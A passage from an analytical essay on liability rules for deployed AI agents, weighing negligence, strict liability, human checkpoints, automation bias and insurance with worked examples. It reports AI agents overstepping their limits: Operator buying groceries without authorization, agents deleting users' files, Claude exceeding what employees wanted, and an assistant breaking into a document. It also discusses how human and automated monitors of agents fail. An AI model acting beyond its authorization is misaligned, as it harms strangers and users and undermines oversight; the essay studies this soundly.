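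Either rule can give the company a reason to keep the checkpoint even if most victims don't sue. Skipping it saves the company $4,000 a month, and the average victim loses $2,000. Under a negligence rule, reviewing costs the company less if it expects at least three of the 50 victims to sue and win. Under strict liability, it has to expect at least four, because it also pays some claims when it does review.

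Even three may be hard to find, though, because few people will hire a lawyer over $2,000. Shavell (2005) notes that victims weigh the cost of suing against the money they could recover, and ignore how lawsuits affect the care firms take. In one of his examples, victims would have to spend 200 to recover 100, so nobody sues, and the injurer skips a precaution that costs 1 and would cut the chance of harm from 100 percent to 1 percent. He expects strict liability to produce more lawsuits and negligence to produce more expensive ones, because the two sides have to argue about whether the injurer was careful enough. For losses this small, the cost of bringing a claim may matter more than the rest of the theory.

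### Whether to run the agent at all

Suppose the agent earns the company $30,000 a month before the cost of review and accidents. Under negligence the company's bill is $14,000, so it makes $16,000 and keeps the agent running. Under strict liability the bill is $54,000, so the company switches the agent off, which leaves society $24,000 a month better off than if the agent kept running.

Each action costs 54 cents, of which 14 cents is review and 40 cents is expected harm to outsiders. Under negligence, the company pays only for the review, so it will give the agent any similar task worth more than 14 cents an action.

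The company could try to keep the agent running by taking away its riskiest actions. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the harmful actions among those they check, the riskiest 5 percent of actions must cause 75 percent of the harm. With those actions removed and no reviewers, the agent would still cause $27,500 of harm a month. The remaining actions would have to earn more than that, which is unlikely for a booking agent that makes its money on payments.

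If customers also gain $40,000 a month from fare comparisons that the company cannot charge for, the agent is worth $70,000 a month and costs $54,000. It should run, but a strictly liable company would still switch it off. A negligence rule would keep it running, which is Ramakrishnan's point. Under strict liability, a subsidy of a little over $24,000 a month would also keep it running.

A court that keeps the negligence rule could raise the standard of care to discourage overuse. Shavell found that the best standard under negligence is probably higher than x* for this reason. If the court required the company to review 20 percent of actions, its bill would be $42,500 and it would switch the agent off. But a rival whose agent earns $60,000 would keep its agent running and spend an extra $30,000 on reviewers to prevent $16,500 of harm. Raising review from 5 to 20 percent would turn the rival's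 agent from a net gain to society of $6,000 a month into a net loss of $7,500.

Outsiders can also prevent some accidents. A hotel could ask for a code before it accepts a cancellation, but it has little reason to do so if the travel company pays for every loss. Shavell pairs strict liability with a defense of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim gets nothing. This makes victims careful, but it doesn't affect how much of the activity they engage in. He proved that no rule based only on losses and care can get both sides' activity levels right, because each side would have to bear the whole loss for that to happen.

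In Shavell's model, the better rule depends on whether it is more important to reduce the injurer's activity or the victim's. He thought this helped explain why the law applies strict liability to especially dangerous activities and wild animals, where the injurer is doing something unusual and the victims are going about normal life. People who book hotel rooms and store a card with a website are also going about normal life, and no one wants them to do less of it. The argument for strict liability is weaker when the victim is a company like Hugging Face, which runs servers as a business and can decide how much to put on the public internet.

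### Care that courts cannot see

A twelve-second review of an action costs 20 cents instead of $2. If the travel company checks its riskiest 5 percent of actions this way, it spends $1,000 a month. Suppose this careless review prevents 10 percent of the harm.

Suppose also that a court can see only that a reviewer exists, so careless review counts as due care. Careless review costs the company $10,000 in all ($1,000 for the review plus $9,000 of its own losses), compared with $14,000 for attentive review. Under negligence the company therefore buys careless review, and outsiders lose $90,000 a month instead of $40,000. Under strict liability the company must also pay for outsiders' losses, so its total is $100,000 with careless review and $54,000 with attentive review. It therefore buys attentive review, even though the court can't see how careful the reviewer is.

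Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which a court can't easily find out. Drivers won't check it enough under negligence, but they will under strict liability. The same logic applies to a human checkpoint, whose value depends almost entirely on whether the reviewer pays attention.

However, courts don't need to detect careless review often to deter it. If it comes to light in one accident in 20, the company expects to pay 5 percent of $90,000, or $4,500, which is more than the $4,000 it saves. A log of approval times might be enough evidence, since nobody can properly do a two-minute check in twelve seconds. But a reviewer who waits two minutes and then clicks "approve" without reading leaves the same log as a careful one. Yao wants courts to use logs where they can, but accepts that pure strict liability compensates victims better when the evidence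 doesn't exist.

Courts can also mistakenly hold a careful company liable. Shavell distinguishes a person's general habit of attention from what the person does at one moment, which is usually all a court can observe. An attentive reviewer who checks 5,000 actions a month will occasionally approve a bad one, and a jury may see that approval without seeing the correct decisions. The company could then lose the case even though it had hired good reviewers and given them enough time.

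Negligence also tends to give companies too little reason to invent better precautions. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that reasonable care requires only well-established safety practices, so only strict liability pushes developers to look for new ones. Suppose the travel company could build a better way of ranking actions by risk for $6,000 a month, so that reviewing 5 percent prevented 70 percent of the harm. The total cost would fall from $54,000 to $49,000, so a strictly liable company would build it. A company liable only for negligence would not, because its own bill would rise from $14,000 to $19,000. A court can require equipment that most of an industry lacks under *The T.J. Hooper*, but the radios in that case were already on sale.

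### When the reviewer trusts the agent too much

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Oytana and Obidzinski, 2025) models a person who uses an AI's prediction to make a risky decision. The AI predicts whether the decision will turn out well, and it is right with probability q. The user can put effort into checking before deciding, but no one else can observe that effort, so a negligence rule cannot cover it. The manufacturer chooses how accurate to make the AI and what to charge for it. If the decision causes harm, the law makes the user pay a share α of the loss and the manufacturer pay the rest.

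If the user knows how accurate the AI is, the best rule is to make the user pay for all the harm. The user then checks carefully and will pay more for an AI that makes fewer mistakes, which gives the manufacturer a reason to build one. In the booking example, this rule matches strict liability for the travel company.

The result changes if the user overestimates the AI. The value of checking is proportional to the chance that the AI is wrong, so a user who puts that chance at 1 percent when it is really 5 percent sees only a fifth of the benefit and checks too little, even when liable for the whole loss. Making the manufacturer pay a share can then improve the outcome, although the user has less reason to check when bearing less of the loss. But in some cases the manufacturer had been overspending on accuracy to impress overconfident buyers, and sharing the loss leads it to make the AI less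 accurate, which makes the user check more. Which effect is larger depends on the numbers, so the model doesn't show that sharing is always better.

*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, an earlier paper by the same economists, reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which the AI handles some situations alone and an inattentive human has to step in for the others. This setup is closer to how many companies use agents.

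Under strict liability, overconfidence could also lead the travel company in the booking example to skip the checkpoint. If it believes its agent does harm five times a month rather than 50, it expects to pay $11,000 without the checkpoint and $14,400 with it. The company would soon discover its mistake, because 50 victims a month would be asking for money. A laboratory whose agents might cause one disaster in ten years would not have frequent claims to learn from.

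### Vague standards and over-caution

The example so far assumes that the travel company knows exactly what a court would require. Craswell and Calfee, in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, point out that legal rules often use vague terms such as "reasonable", and people may have only a rough idea of how a court will apply them. Courts have barely begun to decide how many of an agent's actions a person should review.

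A firm in this position tends to take too much care, at least when the uncertainty is moderate. Suppose reviewing 10 percent of actions costs $20,000 and prevents 68 percent of the harm. The total cost is $55,200, slightly more than the total for reviewing 5 percent. But the company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a court would call 5 percent careless, and no chance that it would call 10 percent careless. Reviewing 5 percent therefore costs the company $14,000 plus 30 percent of the outsiders' $40,000 in losses, or $26,000. Reviewing 10 percent costs it $23,200, so it hires more reviewers.

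This wastes only $1,200 a month, and outsiders lose $8,000 less. But the waste could grow, because courts treat what other firms do as evidence of what is reasonable. Once most travel companies review 10 percent, a company that reviews 5 percent looks careless, and a cautious one will review 15 percent.

Very unpredictable courts can have the opposite effect. If the company thinks a victim has a 3 percent chance of winning whether or not anyone reviewed the action, it will review nothing, because that costs it $13,000 and reviewing 5 percent of actions costs $15,200.

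Under strict liability, the company doesn't have to guess what standard a court will apply. Under negligence, a vague standard has one useful side effect, which Shavell mentions in a footnote. A careful firm that expects to lose some cases anyway has to pay for part of the harm it does, so it has more reason to limit its activity. The travel company that reviews 10 percent and pays $23,200 would still run its agent if it earned $30,000 from it, but would stop if it earned $20,000.

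### Paying for the agent as if it were an employee

Under vicarious liability, the company pays for the harmful actions that would be wrongs if a person had done them. Suppose 40 of the 50 harmful actions fit that description, and the other ten are accidents for which nobody would blame an employee. If the reviewers catch both kinds equally well, the company's bill is $90,000 with no review, $82,000 with careless review, and $46,000 with attentive review of the riskiest 5 percent.

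Under vicarious liability, the court looks at what the agent did and not at how the company reviewed it, so an inattentive reviewer doesn't help the company. The company therefore hires attentive reviewers, as it would under strict liability, and still switches off an agent that earns $30,000 a month but costs $46,000. However, arguing over whether the software did wrong could cost more than a $2,000 claim is worth.

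Gabison and Xian think a negligence rule with possible vicarious liability may suit agents better as they become more autonomous, because the agents' work comes to resemble a service more than a product. The booking example suggests that most of the company's incentive to review carefully would come from vicarious liability. Without it, the company could go back to careless review whenever a court couldn't tell it from careful review.

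### Checkpoints that the developer builds

Suppose instead that only the developer of the model pays for harm to outsiders. The developer would probably build a checkpoint into the product, so the agent asks for approval before any payment or cancellation. But the travel company pays the reviewers. The checkpoint costs it $10,000 a month and saves it $6,000 of its own losses, so it switches the checkpoint off. If the developer locks the setting, the company can tell someone to click "approve" without reading the requests.

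The two companies can bargain over this, as Coase would expect. Attentive review saves the developer $60,000 a month, and the travel company would agree to it for a little over $4,000, so a $10,000 discount would leave both better off. The developer's software also displays each request and can record how long it stays open, so the developer may know more about the reviewer than a court would.

Relying on such a bargain is still risky when the law could give the deployer its own reason to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that if several parties can each reduce a harm, shielding one of them from liability encourages it to invest too little. The AI LEAD Act would create this problem because many deployers would be dismissed from lawsuits. The book also criticizes current law for exposing the person who approves the last step to blame, but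 not the designer of the memory or search system that caused the error.

A developer that pays for the harm but not for the reviewers has a reason to ask for too much review. If the travel company reviewed every action instead of 5 percent of them, the developer would save $20,000 a month and the travel company would spend another $190,000. Customers who can switch to another developer will limit this, but some products would probably still ask for approval far too often.

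Built-in checkpoints also fail. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs in February 2025. OpenAI's safeguards were supposed to make Operator get permission before irreversible steps such as purchases. The reporter, Geoffrey Fowler, had logged it in to his grocery account but never authorized a purchase. Fowler could stop using Operator because he was its user, but a stranger whose card was charged in a similar failure would not have that choice.

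*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues for shifting more liability to developers as models become more autonomous, because the firms that deploy them can then do less to prevent harm. This argument is less convincing for payments and cancellations, where those firms can still require a person's approval.

### Keeping both companies exposed

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule for robots under which a careless operator pays for the harm, and a careless victim gets nothing if the operator was careful. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect.

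In their model, the expected harm is (wz/r)p(x, y)L. The operator chooses care x and activity level w, the victim chooses care y and activity level z, and the manufacturer chooses how much to spend on research, r. Unlike care, research doesn't have to be repeated every time someone uses the robot. The economists also assume that better robots make human care less effective, so a checkpoint is worth less as the technology improves.

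They found that the rule gives operators and victims the right incentives to be careful, and manufacturers the right incentive to do research. The weakness is again overuse of the robot, because a careful operator pays nothing for accidents. They propose that the manufacturer measure use and charge for it.

In the booking example, the developer would expect to pay $40,000 a month, or 40 cents an action, for accidents caused by a careful travel company's agent. If it passes that on as a fee per action, the travel company's bill is $14,000 plus $40,000, the same as under strict liability, and it switches the agent off. With a flat subscription, one more action would add nothing to the company's liability costs. Many AI developers already charge business customers by use, so a fee per action is realistic, although a fair fee would be higher for a payment than for a message.

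The rule also gives the developer a reason to record the operator's carelessness, because proving it moves the loss to the operator. That would help with careless review. But the developer would have no similar reason to record its own mistakes, so a court should not rely on its logs alone.

Guerra and her colleagues exclude fully autonomous robots, because an operator who controls nothing can't be careless. Most deployers of AI agents have some control, since they choose the agent's permissions.

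### The rules compared

The table covers the version of the example where the agent earns $30,000 a month and customers gain nothing extra. It assumes that victims sue, everyone judges the risks correctly, and each firm can pay what it owes.

| Rule | Actions reviewed | Quality of review | Scale of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | None | No review | The agent runs, at a cost to the company of 10 cents an action |
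| Negligence, if courts can judge the quality of review | Riskiest 5% | Attentive | The agent runs, at 14 cents |
| Negligence, if courts see only that a reviewer exists | Riskiest 5% | Careless | The agent runs, at 10 cents |
| Negligence with a vague standard | Often more than 5% | Attentive where courts can check it | The agent runs, at 23 cents if the company reviews 10% |
| Strict liability for the deployer | Riskiest 5% | Attentive | The company switches the agent off, because it would cost 54 cents |
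| Vicarious liability | Riskiest 5% | Attentive | The company switches the agent off, because it would cost 46 cents |
| Only the developer is liable | None, unless the developer locks the checkpoint or offers a discount for using it | Careless, unless the developer monitors it | The agent runs on a cheap flat subscription, but a fee that covers the harm would stop it |
| A careless deployer pays, otherwise the developer does and charges by use | Riskiest 5% | Attentive if the developer or a court can check it | The company switches the agent off, because it would cost 54 cents |

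## Whether human checkpoints prevent harm, and who is blamed when they fail

The travel company's attentive reviewers caught 80 percent of the harmful actions they checked. Recent evidence suggests that most people who approve agents' actions today catch far fewer, so the benefit of any liability rule that encourages checkpoints depends on the kind of checkpoint a firm builds.

### How often people approve

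Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which may ask a programmer for permission dozens of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. Its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 percent.

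Careful reviewers can also have a high approval rate. If one deletion in 10,000 is a mistake, as at the firm that keeps hotel reservations, a perfect reviewer approves 99.99 percent of deletions. Better evidence of how closely people review comes from Claude Code, whose users rejected 39 percent of the plans it showed them but only 3 percent of its requests for individual actions. A plan gives people more to disagree with, but they also seem to think harder about it.

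*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own usage data, reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20 percent of the time, and that by 750 sessions they did so more than 40 percent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had moved from approving each step to intervening when something looked wrong. That can work for a programmer who can undo a bad edit, but it doesn't prevent harm to a stranger whose card the agent has already charged.

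Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 20.6 percent said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. People may well overstate their own care, so the share who read requests carefully is probably lower. One interviewee objected to having to click something "every 10 seconds".

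### How many bad actions reviewers catch

In the largest direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, in which a separate AI model judges each proposed action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

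Anthropic published these results to explain why it was switching customers to the automated check. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so a programmer guarding a live database would probably do better. But a company's reviewer protecting strangers is in much the same position as the testers, because someone else would suffer the loss.

People did better in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6 percent of those seven, spending about eight seconds on each request. They saw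 only 18 requests, all in plain language, which may explain much of why they did better than Anthropic's testers.

Yan also let some participants write rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. This group blocked only about 40 percent of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

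These results fit earlier research. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does on its own, the less practice its operator gets at taking over. For their 1999 paper *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a reliable but imperfect automated aid. The volunteers missed events the aid failed to flag, and followed its bad advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Psychologists call this automation bias.

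In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents make human review less reliable, because they produce more plans, commands and explanations than anyone can read and because long use of AI weakens the skills a reviewer needs. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence for weaker skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing.

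None of these experiments tested employees protecting outsiders from a company's agent, and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real workplaces, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The figures are so far only a rough guide to what a hotel chain's reviewers would catch.

### What makes a checkpoint useful

The decline after 50 requests is a strong reason to send reviewers fewer requests. Anthropic examined almost a million actions by agents that its business customers had built, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. A deployer that reviewed only those would show its staff 80 requests for every 10,000 actions. The share would be higher for an agent that mainly makes payments, because nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering, where most changes are easy to reverse.

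Reviewers also need to know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. In the debt-collection example, the lender's reviewer would learn very little from "Send email to hospital?" but would probably stop the email if the request read "Tell this borrower's employer that she committed fraud?"

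Reviewers also need enough time. Eight seconds may be enough to refuse a lounge pass, but not to check whether a borrower committed fraud. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting the number of approvals an hour and having the deployer pause less important agents or add reviewers when the queue grows too long.

Reviewers need to be able to refuse in practice. The same framework would let them stop an agent, revoke its access and undo actions that have not yet taken effect. Some products offer only "allow" and "deny", while others let the reviewer edit the action first, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A "deny" button does little good if the reviewer's manager counts cleared requests and complains about delays.

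Finally, the checkpoint has to come before the harm. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Kai, an engineer, describes relying on the automated check for all his own coding, but when the agent reviews other teams' code on his behalf, he reads each review before it goes out. A deployer could likewise put its reviewers at the point where the agent's work reaches outsiders.

### Automated checks and limits on permissions

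Limits on an agent's permissions don't depend on a person noticing a problem. An agent without a payment tool cannot pay the wrong person, and the UK AI Security Institute's agent could not have contacted a real maintainer from a closed network. But a limit can have a flaw, as OpenAI's package server did, and every permission a firm removes makes the agent less useful.

Automated review lets the agent keep more permissions. Software can read every action, and in Anthropic's experiment its reviews did not get worse as sessions got longer. Software already does most of the reviewing at scale. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), less than 0.01 percent of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review.

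Anthropic tested an early version of the automated check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic called the check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems. A flaw in an automated check can also affect every customer at once, whereas tired reviewers at different firms make different mistakes.

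In the booking example, the riskiest 5 percent of the agent's actions cause 75 percent of the harm. Reviewers who catch 13.6 percent of that harm would prevent about 10 percent of the total, as careless review did in the earlier example, and leave outsiders with losses of about $90,000 a month. Software that catches 89 percent would leave them with about $33,000. These catch rates are for dangerous coding commands and may not carry over to booking mistakes. If they do, a law that accepts only human approval as reasonable care would push the company toward the safeguard that leaves outsiders with nearly three times the losses.

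Adding a human reviewer to automated screening helps little if both do the same job. Anthropic's testers caught only six dangerous commands that the automated check had missed. People are more useful for the few decisions that software handles badly, such as whether anyone agreed to an action.

The Hand formula treats human review like any other precaution, so the danger comes from statutes and industry standards that specifically require a person, as the EU AI Act's oversight duties do for high-risk systems. A better rule would measure how many bad actions the whole system catches and let the deployer decide how to combine people, software and limits on permissions.

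### Ben Green's critique and the case for oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He objected that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to frontline staff. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal.

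Defenders of oversight accept much of this but think oversight can be improved. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux argues that institutions should plan for fallible overseers, for example by limiting their terms, having them decide in groups and making them give reasons. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers build in pauses at important moments and that deployers rotate reviewers and train them to recognize fatigue.

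The evidence partly supports each side. Anthropic's 13.6 percent is about as bad as Green would expect. But users rejected 39 percent of plans, and Yan's participants blocked 59.6 percent of unrequested actions, which suggests that people can be useful when they get fewer and clearer questions. Green's demand for evidence still holds, though, and would be easy to apply to private companies. A deployer that points to its reviewers in court should have to show that they catch mistakes.

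### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over it, and so protect the system and the company behind it. She compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. The pilots received much of the blame, though automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

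The idea does not excuse every human who relies on a machine. Yao discusses *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The court was right to blame the lawyers, who could have looked up the cases and who kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed.

Two road accidents test the idea on outsiders.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

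On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and relied on the operator to step in. Its managers could review recordings of their operators but rarely did. Several months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor oversight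 of its operators as a contributing factor.

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The state charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

This is close to what Elish described, except that Vasquez deserved some of the blame, because she could have looked at the road and probably could have prevented the crash. Only she was prosecuted, although Uber had given her a job at which people predictably fail, removed the colleague who might have noticed her inattention, and seldom checked how she was doing.

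Uber was more exposed under civil law. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness at work, so Herzberg's family had a strong claim against Uber whether the software or Vasquez was to blame. Uber settled with them within two weeks on undisclosed terms. If Vasquez had worked for an independent contractor, Uber could more easily have denied responsibility for her mistakes.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

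Tesla relied on its customers to supervise Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

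In August 2025 a Miami jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal court, was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

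Business groups defend Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, that drivers knew they had to pay attention, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to check that drivers were watching, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane.

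When McGee ignored the car's warnings to pay attention, it disabled Autopilot, but he could get it back by shifting into park and then into drive. This happened 23 times in the three months he owned the car, including once on the drive that ended in the crash, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. One of the victims' experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this opinion speculative, but the judge let the jury hear it.

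McGee had real control of the car, so he was not a pure crumple zone either. The jury gave him most of the blame but also held Tesla liable, which seems fair on the evidence. But blaming the nearest person also hurts the victims financially, because Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the compensation. About $86 million of the roughly $129 million total therefore fell on an individual driver.

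### Which rules let a firm hide behind a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer at the travel company spends twelve seconds on a charge to a stranger's card and approves it. How much this nominal review protects the company depends on the liability rule.

| Rule | Does a nominal reviewer protect the firm? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes, if the court asks only whether a reviewer existed | The firm appears to have taken reasonable care |
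| Strict liability for the deployer | No | The firm pays whoever approved the action |
| Vicarious liability for the agent | No | The court looks at what the agent did |
| Only the developer is liable | Sometimes | The developer can blame the customer who approved the action |
| A careless deployer pays, otherwise the developer does | Yes, until someone proves that the review was careless | The developer has a reason to prove it |

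Even under negligence, a human reviewer protects the company less than it seems when the reviewer is an employee. If the victim proves that the employee carelessly approved the charge, the company is vicariously liable. If the employee did as well as anyone could with twelve seconds per request, the victim can argue that the company was careless to set that pace. Cases where the victim can prove neither are harder.

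A human reviewer protects a company from blame more effectively when the company isn't responsible for the reviewer, who may be a contractor in another country or a customer. Consumer agents routinely ask their users for approval. If Alice's assistant had woken her and asked, "Use alternative access method to retrieve document?", she might well have pressed "yes". The provider could then have argued that she authorized the break-in, although the request didn't mention one. A court should count an approval against a user only if the request made clear what the agent was going to do and whom it might harm.

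Under strict liability, a company can't use its human reviewer as a defense against the victim's claim, but the reviewer may still be treated unfairly. A travel company that pays for every accident may still fire an employee who approved 5,000 requests a month and missed one error. The company has a reason to ask first whether anyone could have caught the error, because firing the employee won't reduce the next month's claims.

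### How to expose a nominal reviewer

Besides the twelve-second approvals, the travel company's log would show how many requests each person handled in a shift and whether they approved them faster toward the end. The approval rate is weaker evidence, because even a good reviewer approves nearly all requests when nearly all are safe.

The best way to test reviewers is for the deployer or an outside auditor to add actions it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers stop. Both *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommend this. If the travel company planted 20 mistakes in a month, a reviewer who catches 80 percent would stop about 16, and one as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would stop about three. The test would also expose a reviewer who waits two minutes and then approves without reading, which the log alone would not.

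A company might avoid such a test for fear that a claimant would use the results against it. Courts could remove that incentive by giving little weight to reviewers whom a company has never tested. They should also ask what the company did after a bad result. Tesla's car had recorded 23 lapses of attention by its driver, and it kept restoring the driver's access to Autopilot.

Evidence that reviewers perform badly can also help the deployer. If a victim complains that there was no checkpoint, and reviewers catch only 13.6 percent of dangerous actions, the deployer can answer that a reviewer would have approved the action anyway. The victim's best reply is to compare the deployer's system with a good one, such as a system that sends a few clear requests to an attentive person, or an automated check that blocks 89 percent of dangerous actions. Either could have had a more than 50 percent chance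 of preventing the harm, which is what the ordinary rule on causation requires.

The victim also has to obtain the records. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have key data from the Key Largo crash, and that a hacker working for the victims' side then recovered the data from the car's computer. Someone with a $2,000 claim over an agent's card charge is unlikely to hire a hacker, so deployers should have to keep their approval logs and hand them over when a victim has a plausible case.

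## What happens when the liable firm cannot pay

A victim can obtain the logs, win in court and still collect almost nothing, because the company has too little money. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The travel company could probably pay for its $2,000 mistakes out of revenue. The problem arises when a small firm runs an agent that could cause far more damage than the firm can pay for.

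### A $2 million firm and a $50 million accident

Suppose a firm worth $2 million runs an agent that updates software for other businesses. Each year there is a 2 percent chance that the agent causes outsiders $50 million of harm. A human checkpoint costing $300,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.5 percent. Expected harm would fall from $1 million a year to $250,000, and this $750,000 reduction is well worth the cost of the checkpoint.

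The firm can lose at most $2 million, whatever a court awards. Under strict liability, the checkpoint cuts its expected loss from $40,000 a year to $10,000, which saves it $30,000 a year. Under negligence, a firm with the checkpoint owes nothing, so the checkpoint saves it at most $40,000 a year. The firm therefore won't spend $300,000 on the checkpoint under either rule.

According to Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), a firm treats any harm larger than its assets as if it were only as large as its assets. In the example, a strictly liable firm would buy the checkpoint only if it had at least $20 million in assets. Under negligence, $15 million would be enough, because buying the checkpoint removes the firm's whole risk of paying, while under strict liability it removes only three-quarters. Negligence therefore works somewhat better than strict liability when firms have few assets,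 as Shavell also found.

The firm may also run an agent that it should switch off. If the agent earns $200,000 a year, it isn't worth running, because its total cost is $550,000 even with the checkpoint. But the firm expects to pay only $40,000, so it keeps the agent running. A rich company can put itself in the same position by running its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with few assets, since courts seldom make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts.

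### Compulsory insurance

Suppose the law required the firm to carry $50 million of liability insurance. An insurer that expects to pay out $1 million a year without the checkpoint and $250,000 with it can set its premiums to match. The firm would then save $750,000 in premiums by spending $300,000 on the checkpoint. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes compulsory cover for certain uses of AI and compares it to the insurance drivers must carry.

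The firm would not buy this cover voluntarily, because it would be paying $1 million a year to protect $2 million in assets from a 2 percent risk.

The table shows the firm's expected yearly cost under strict liability, leaving out the insurer's own costs and profit.

| Insurance | Without the checkpoint | With the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $310,000 |
| $50 million, with a lower premium for the checkpoint | $1,000,000 | $550,000 |
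| $50 million, with the same premium either way | $1,000,000 | $1,300,000 |
| $5 million, with a lower premium for the checkpoint | $140,000 | $335,000 |

The firm adds the checkpoint only in the second row. In the third, the insurer cannot see whether the checkpoint exists, so the firm gets no discount for it. The firm also has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer now pays for the accident. In the fourth, the required cover is too small to make the checkpoint worth its cost to the firm. A legal minimum of $18 million would be enough, but victims would still not be fully compensated.

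An insurer can't work out what to charge a firm just by asking whether a person approves its agent's actions, because the firm could truthfully answer "yes" even if its reviewer spends twelve seconds on each request. If that reviewer stops one accident in ten, the insurer should charge $900,000 and may be charging $250,000. With one such customer, the insurer would wait more than 50 years on average to see an accident. With 100, it would see nearly two a year, so insurers can learn about rare accidents much faster than the firms that cause them.

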